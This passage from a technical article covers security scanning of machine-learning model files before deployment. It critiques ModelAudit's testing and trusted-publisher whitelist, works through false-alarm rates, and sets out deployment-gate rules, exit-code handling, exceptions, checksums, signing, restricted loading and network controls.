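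Even these limits hold only if the models were a random sample that the developers hadn't seen before. Chhabria calls the final test a "regression run", which usually means repeating earlier tests to check that nothing has broken. The test may have included models that Promptfoo had already used to correct ModelAudit's mistakes.

Promptfoo also decided for itself which findings were correct. In the same article, Chhabria presents several "critical" findings as real threats that other scanners missed. One concerns a 396 MB Tagalog language model, which ModelAudit flagged for loading custom classes and for 21 calls to `torch.storage._load_from_bytes`. PyTorch writes that call when somebody saves tensors with Python's ordinary pickle module. The call is risky because it loads a second pickle stored inside the first, but Chhabria doesn't identify anything harmful in the file. An independent reviewer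 might well count this finding as a false alarm.

ModelAudit has another feature that can make its false-positive rate look lower. According to its package page, it downgrades warnings and critical findings to "info" messages for more than 7,440 trusted models. About 540 of these are among the most downloaded on Hugging Face, and 6,900 come from 18 organisations such as Meta, Google and Microsoft. The feature is on by default, and Chhabria doesn't state whether it was on during the tests. If it was, a test on popular models could show no false alarms even if the scanner had flagged many of those models.

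ModelAudit recognises a trusted model by the name in its web address, folder path or metadata. A name doesn't prove that the files are the ones the publisher released, and someone who gains access to a trusted publisher's account can upload a malicious version under the same name. In the package page's example, ModelAudit lowers a pickle import in a Meta safetensors file from a warning to "info". A reviewer should want to see that finding at full severity. A team can turn the whitelist off by setting `use_hf_whitelist` to false, and should do so before measuring ModelAudit's accuracy.

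Chhabria also reports that ModelAudit found 16 issues in 11 test files while ModelScan found 3. This doesn't show which scanner is more accurate, because one file can produce several issues and some may be false alarms.

### When malicious files are rare

Malicious files made up about 9% of Qin and colleagues' benchmark but are much rarer in practice. Digregorio and colleagues found 23 on Hugging Face, about 3 in every 10,000 files they tested. When nearly all files are harmless, even a low false-positive rate produces far more false alarms than real detections.

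Suppose that a company scans 100,000 pickle files, of which 10 are malicious. The other 99,990 are harmless. At picklescan's false-positive rate, the number of false alarms is:

99,990 × 0.287 ≈ 28,700

The same calculation for all four scanners, assuming that every scan finishes, gives these results:

| Scanner | False alarms | Malicious files flagged | Flagged files that are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
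| ModelScan | 4,900 | 9 | 1 in 540 |
| picklescan | 28,700 | 10 | 1 in 2,900 |
| Fickling, default list | 99,500 | 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| DITTO | 700 | 10 | 1 in 71 |

If a reviewer needs five minutes for each flagged file, reviewing picklescan's alarms would take about 2,400 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work. ModelScan's would take about 410 hours and DITTO's about 60. But DITTO would need almost five days to scan the files on one computer, compared with less than six hours for picklescan.

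ModelScan's row looks better than it should, because some scans don't finish. At the benchmark's coverage rate, about 20,700 of the 100,000 files would have no verdict and would need scanning with another tool.

The general formula for the share of flagged files that are malicious is:

share = p(1 − FNR) / [p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR]

Here p is the proportion of malicious files, FNR is the false-negative rate and FPR is the false-positive rate. With DITTO's error rates, the share is about 93% in the benchmark and 1.4% among the 100,000 files. DITTO's F1 score falls from 0.97 to 0.03, even though its error rates are the same. An F1 score from a benchmark with many malicious files therefore doesn't indicate how many false alarms a team will face.

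A scanner that catches all 10 malicious files would need a false-positive rate of about 0.01%, or one harmless file in 10,000, for half of the files it flags to be malicious. To show such a rate with 95% confidence, its developers would have to scan about 30,000 harmless files without a false alarm. That is more than 30 times as many as Qin and colleagues' benchmark contains.

Scanners tend to be wrong about the same files, which limits how many false alarms a second scanner can remove. ModelScan flagged none of the 476 harmless files in the first group above, but it flagged all 21 that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe". When picklescan and ModelScan both flag a YOLO model, the cause is probably the same call to `getattr`.

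False alarms repeat, so a reviewer can deal with many at once. In Kellas and colleagues' survey, the models that PyTorch's restricted loader would block used only 36 different functions outside its default list. A reviewer can examine each function once and record exactly how harmless models use it. For YOLO11, the reviewer would record that `getattr` may fetch the `forward` method from Detect. Approving `getattr` for every purpose would remove the same alarms but would also let through malicious files that use it.

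## Deciding whether a model may be deployed

A *deployment gate* is the automated check that a model must pass before it reaches production. Scanners miss some harmful files and flag some safe ones, so the gate needs three results: pass the model, hold it for a reviewer, or block it. The strictest result for any file should apply to the whole folder, because teams usually deploy the folder as a unit.

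### Blocking rules

Each rule has to combine the type of finding with its location.

| Finding | Location | Action |
|---|---|---|
| A program that passes the header checks | Tensor data | Block and investigate |
| Executable headers | A format that is executable by design, such as a llamafile | Hold for separate approval, after a comparison with the official release |
| A working credential | Any file | Block; the owner revokes it, then the team cleans and rescans the file |
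| A possible credential that the team can't test | Any file | Hold until the owner answers |
| A call that opens a network connection | Load-time code | Block |
| A network operation | The model's own graph | Block |
| A call to a function outside the allowlist | A pickle | Hold for a reviewer |
| A URL | A model card or a standard link field | Record |
| A timeout, parsing error, missing scanner or unsupported archive | Any file | No pass until a scan is complete |

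A file that wasn't fully scanned could contain anything else listed in the table. Teams will still be most tempted to relax the rule on incomplete scans, because timeouts usually have harmless causes.

Promptfoo sorts ModelAudit's findings into critical, warning and info. These labels help a team decide what to review first, but they are a poor substitute for the team's own rules because they don't reflect, for example, whether production will ever load the file.

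### One repository through the gate

Suppose a company wants to deploy a language model that one of its researchers fine-tuned two years ago. The repository contains a 40 GB GGUF file, a 2 GB pickle checkpoint left over from training, and a small configuration file. The gate runs ModelAudit on all three. Suppose also that the team tested ModelAudit with a planted program and found that it doesn't search GGUF tensor data. The gate therefore also runs a byte search for executables and provider keys, which reads 100 MB per second and stops after 300 seconds per file.

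| File | Read by the byte search | Finding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| model.gguf | 30 of 40 GB, in 300 s | Licence link in the metadata | Incomplete |
| checkpoint.pt | All, in 20 s | The pickle calls `urllib.request.urlretrieve` during loading | Block |
| config.json | All, in under 1 s | A key for the company's cloud storage | Block if it works |

At this speed, the GGUF file needs 40,000 / 100 = 400 seconds, so the search stopped with 10 GB unread.

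A security analyst reviews the pickle with `pickletools` and finds that the call downloads a vocabulary file from one of the company's own servers. The researcher had saved a custom tokenizer that fetches this file whenever it loads. This isn't an attack, but anyone who gained control of that server could change what the model loads, so the checkpoint stays blocked. Production needs only the GGUF file, so the team drops the checkpoint from the release.

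The storage key belongs to the company, so the analyst can test it, and it works. The researcher revokes it and removes it from the configuration file, which now has a new checksum and needs another scan.

The team then raises the time limit to 1,800 seconds, the value in Promptfoo's *CI/CD Integration* for models of 8 GB or more. The search of the GGUF file finishes in 400 seconds and finds five copies of the ELF signature, about as many as chance would produce in 40 GB of 4-bit weights. None passes the header checks. The byte searches take 12 minutes in total. The gate records the licence link. The company's security lead approves model.gguf and the new config.json, and rejects checkpoint.pt.

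The same findings in a stranger's repository should lead to a different decision. The team couldn't test the key, and the team should reject the whole repository if the pickle contacted an unknown server, because a publisher who has put one attack in a folder may have put another where the scanner doesn't look.

### Exit codes, strict mode and reports

When a command-line program finishes, it returns a number called an exit code. A pipeline, the series of automatic steps that leads to a release, uses this number to decide whether to continue. ModelAudit has three exit codes:

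| Exit code | Meaning | What the gate should do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No issues found | Continue with the other checks |
| 1 | Warnings or critical findings | Apply the blocking rules |
| 2 | Scan errors, such as a timeout, an unreadable file or no scanned files | Fix the cause and scan again |

The gate should treat any other code like code 2. For example, a Linux program that runs out of memory often ends with code 137.

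Promptfoo writes that exit code 1 calls for review but doesn't necessarily block deployment, and that only code 2 means the scan itself failed. A developer could easily dismiss code 2 as a technical nuisance and make the pipeline stop only on code 1, which would deploy every model whose scan failed. If the scanner reads 100 MB per second, ModelAudit's default limit of 300 seconds would cause a failure on any file above 30 GB that it tries to read in full.

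The documentation doesn't specify which exit code ModelAudit returns when a scan has both findings and unread files, so the gate should also read the detailed report.

Some of Promptfoo's sample pipelines can lose scan results. One GitHub sample adds `|| true` to the scan command, which makes the pipeline continue whatever the exit code. A later step counts the critical findings in the reports, but it leaves out any scan that failed before writing its report. The sample also names each report after the model file without its folder, so if two folders each contain a `pytorch_model.bin`, the second report overwrites the first.

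Other samples, including one in Promptfoo's guide to the language model supply chain, upload the report in the step after the scan. GitHub normally skips the remaining steps when one fails, so a scan with findings would stop the job before the upload, and the security team would receive reports only for clean models. The upload step needs a condition that makes it run every time.

Promptfoo recommends running its scanner, ModelAudit, in strict mode for production. According to ModelAudit's package page, this mode fails on warnings, scans all file types and checks licences more strictly, so it can block a model for a legal reason rather than a security one. Promptfoo also lists warnings under exit code 1 without mentioning strict mode, so it is unclear whether the mode changes how warnings are handled. A team can check by running the scan with and without strict mode on a file that produces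 only a warning.

Promptfoo's strict sample checks the scan's exit code in a separate step. GitHub starts a new shell for each step, so the check always succeeds. The sample still blocks bad models because a failed scan stops the job before the check runs. If somebody let the job continue after a failure to upload the report, the sample would no longer block them. It is safer to save the exit code in the scanning step, upload the report, and then decide whether to block the model.

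ModelAudit can write its report in JSON, which suits a gate that applies its own rules, or in SARIF, a standard format that GitHub can display next to the code. JFrog's *Scan Your ML Models* describes a similar command, still in beta, that writes both formats and has an option to hide findings below a chosen severity. The gate should leave that option off and do its own filtering, so that the stored report is complete. JFrog's platform doesn't currently keep these scan results, so the team has to save them.

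### Exceptions

A reviewer will sometimes clear a finding that the scanner will report again on the next run. An exception saves the team from repeating the review. It should cover one finding in one exact file, as in this invented record:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| File | detector.pt, with its full SHA-256 checksum |
| Finding | The pickle uses `getattr` to fetch `forward` from Detect |
| Reason | Normal for YOLO11; the reviewer read the instructions |
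| Approved by | A named security analyst outside the project |
| Expires | 6 January 2027 |

The checksum is the most important part of an exception because it ties the exception to one exact file and stops matching if a single byte changes. An exception for the filename "detector.pt" would also apply to a malicious file that somebody later uploads under that name. The recorded reason lets the next reviewer judge whether the decision still holds. Without an expiry date, exceptions accumulate until nobody remembers why they exist. When one expires, the gate should block the next deployment and notify the owner, but it doesn't have to shut down a model that is already running.

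A model that the team retrains every week would need a new exception each week, because its checksum changes. A rule that permits only the recorded behaviour, whatever the file's checksum, is better for these models. No exception or rule should ever clear a working credential or an unexplained program in tensor data.

Promptfoo says ModelAudit doesn't support configuration files, so the exceptions have to be part of the gate. The gate reads the JSON report, removes the findings that have a valid exception, and applies the blocking rules to the rest. Turning off a scanner with `--exclude-scanner` is a poor alternative because it removes that scanner's findings for every file in the run.

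A clean result can also become outdated, because new scanner versions detect more. Promptfoo suggests full scans every day or week. At 100 MB per second, rescanning 50 models of 40 GB each takes about five and a half hours, so most companies can scan weekly.

### Lists of trusted publishers

Some gates apply looser rules to models from well-known publishers, as ModelAudit does by default. This removes many false alarms with little effort, because large companies publish many of the most popular models and rarely upload anything malicious.

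If an account on the list is compromised, a malicious upload can get through just when the scan matters most. Kellas and colleagues found more than 500 models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel that were available only as pickle, and a malicious version of any of them could run code when loaded.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) recommends choosing reputable providers but warns that this doesn't eliminate all risk, and that organisations should treat everything from the web as untrusted. A sensible compromise is to let a list of trusted publishers affect only the order of review and the handling of findings that the gate records without blocking deployment. The blocking rules should apply to every publisher.

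### Hashes and signatures

Production should run exactly the bytes that the gate scanned. The team can make sure of this in four steps:

1. Copy the model to storage that nobody can modify.
2. Scan that copy and calculate each file's SHA-256 checksum.
3. Write a list of all the files with their checksums, and calculate the checksum of the list.
4. Have the production machine recalculate everything before it loads the model, and refuse to load it if anything differs.

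The list protects against added files as well as changed ones. If somebody adds a loader.py to the folder after the scan, every original checksum still matches, but the new file isn't on the list. For the 40 GB model, the check takes another 400 seconds at 100 MB per second. The team can run it once, when it copies the model to a production machine that nobody else can write to.

*Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), guidance from the US National Security Agency and six partner agencies, recommends keeping the checksums in a secure vault, apart from the model. This makes it harder for an attacker to change both.

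A digital signature can show who made a file, which a checksum can't. The signer uses a private key to sign the list of checksums, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) presents model signing as a foundation for verifying where a model came from and whether it is authentic. If the publisher keeps the private key separate from its Hugging Face account, an attacker who takes over the account can upload a new model but can't sign it with that key. This makes a signature much better evidence than a name on a list of trusted publishers.

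Signatures can't detect malicious changes made before the publisher signed the model. The Australian Cyber Security Centre similarly warns that checksums and signatures for training data confirm only that the data matches what the source published.

The team should also have its own signing key. When a model passes the gate, the gate uses this key to sign the model's list of files, and production accepts only models with that signature. This prevents developers from accidentally deploying a model they downloaded directly from the internet.

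### Safer formats and restricted loading

A pickle that passes the scan may still contain an attack that the scanner missed. The best remedy is to avoid loading the pickle in production. Many publishers offer a safetensors copy of the same weights, and a team should use it if it exists. Otherwise, the team can convert the file itself:

1. Start a disposable virtual machine without network access or credentials, and copy the pickle into it.
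2. Load the pickle there, with a restricted loader if possible.
3. Save the tensors as safetensors and the settings as plain JSON.
4. Copy out only the new files and delete the machine.
5. Scan the new files, test the model and record the new checksums.

Loading the pickle may run malicious code that could tamper with the new files, so the team has to treat those files as untrusted until they pass the scan. A normal conversion copies the weights exactly, so data hidden in the low-order bits survives unless the team also sanitises those bits. The old pickle should not stay in the production folder, where somebody could still load it.

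Some models don't convert easily because they depend on custom Python objects. For these, a restricted loader limits what the pickle can do. PickleBall, a loader built by Kellas and colleagues, has one list of the functions and classes that a pickle may import and another of the functions it may call, for each machine-learning library. If a pickle imports something that isn't on the import list, PickleBall substitutes an empty object and raises an error only if the program tries to use it. This lets some models work even though the list is incomplete.

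PickleBall added only about 2.6% to the loading time, but it rejected 51 of the 252 harmless models in the researchers' test. A team that adopts it needs a plan for harmless models that it rejects, or developers will switch the restriction off. The team can convert these models in isolation or have a reviewer approve each missing function.

Kellas and colleagues point out that a malicious pickle could still do harm under a restricted loader by calling permitted functions in a harmful order or with harmful inputs, though they didn't know of any attack that does this. Their design also assumes that the library itself is trustworthy.

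### Blocking outbound traffic

Most model servers have to answer requests but don't need to contact the internet, so the team can configure the firewall to refuse all outgoing connections except those to a few named internal services. NSA guidance recommends such allowlists, along with running models in hardened containers or virtual machines. An allowlist stops many attacks that a static scan misses, including those in which the code assembles the address it will contact while it runs.

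The list of sites the server may contact should be short and should not include the site where the model came from. Attackers have stored programs on Hugging Face, so a server that can reach Hugging Face can download them. The team should download everything the model needs before deployment. It should also block outside name lookups, which can carry small amounts of data to an attacker.

A firewall can't prevent malicious code from deleting files or reading data on the same machine, so the model should run with as few permissions as possible. Blocked connections should also trigger an alert. If a model that passed the scan tries to contact an unknown address, the team should take it out of service and find out which file the attempt came from.

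### Protecting the scanner

A scanner routinely reads hostile files, and a flaw in its code can let one of them take over the process. The memory errors that ClamAV's developers fixed in 2026 show that this risk is real. An attacker who controls the scanner can make it report the file as clean, or steal any credentials on the machine.

ModelAudit needs access tokens to scan models directly from Hugging Face, Amazon's cloud storage or other services, and it reads these tokens from environment variables. It is safer to have one machine hold the tokens and download the files without opening them, and another scan the files without network access or credentials. The team should delete the scanning environment after each model so that one malicious file can't affect the next scan. The gate's signing key belongs on a third machine that never opens a model file.

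File names can be dangerous too. Promptfoo's sample for the Jenkins automation server inserts each file's name directly into a shell command. Someone who can add a file to the repository could choose a name that the shell would run as a command on the build server before the scan started. The pipeline should pass names to the scanner as data, or scan a whole folder with a fixed name.

Some of the scanner's options can weaken the gate. ModelAudit's `--trust-loaders` option, for extracting metadata, may deserialize model content, so the gate should never use it. ModelAudit also caches scan results, but running it with `--no-cache` ensures that the gate's decision is based on a new scan.

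The scanner is also a software package that somebody could tamper with. Most of Promptfoo's samples install the newest version, so a malicious release would reach the gate automatically. The team should instead choose one version and verify its checksum. ModelAudit's package page gives checksums for release 0.2.45 and a signed record of its source code and build process. Before switching to a newer version, the team should repeat its tests with planted programs and keys.

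### What official guidance asks for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) as SP 800-218A. The publication recommends verifying the integrity, origin and security of any acquired model before using it, and scanning it for vulnerabilities and malicious content. The task containing both recommendations is rated high priority. The publication also recommends scanning all models, including an organisation's own, for malware and backdoors, and continuously checking development environments for passwords and keys in plain text.

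Two other recommendations support the rules for incomplete scans and held models. Organisations should document which parts of a model their security practices don't cover, and consider requiring human approval when a check finds risk above a set level.

Booth and colleagues only suggest considering safer file formats, under a low-priority task about build tools. The Australian Cyber Security Centre lists secure formats first among its measures for models and writes that these formats rarely have significant disadvantages. For a team that still uses pickle, the Australian advice is better, because changing the format removes a risk that scanners can only reduce.

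The NSA guidance covers deployment and operation, which the NIST publication excludes. It advises organisations to inspect a new model in a secure development zone, with approved AI-specific scanners "if and when available", before running it in their normal environment. It also recommends preparing automatic rollbacks so that a team can quickly return to the last known good version.

The newer Australian guidance appeared in October 2025, and its March 2026 edition is backed by agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It recommends keeping a registry of model versions that the organisation has verified, tested and approved. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), which summarises the March changes, lists new sections on quarantining outside data and on testing whether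 models perform as expected. The guidance suggests using model scanners but cautions that it can be hard to verify how well security tools work, and that users should assess this themselves.

These documents leave each organisation to choose its own time limits, reviewers and expiry dates. Booth and colleagues write that their document is "not a checklist", and the Australian guidance tells organisations to set priorities according to their own risks. A company can still use NIST's numbering in its policy. For example, citing PW.4.4.R2, the recommendation to scan acquired models, next to a blocking rule shows an auditor why the rule exists.
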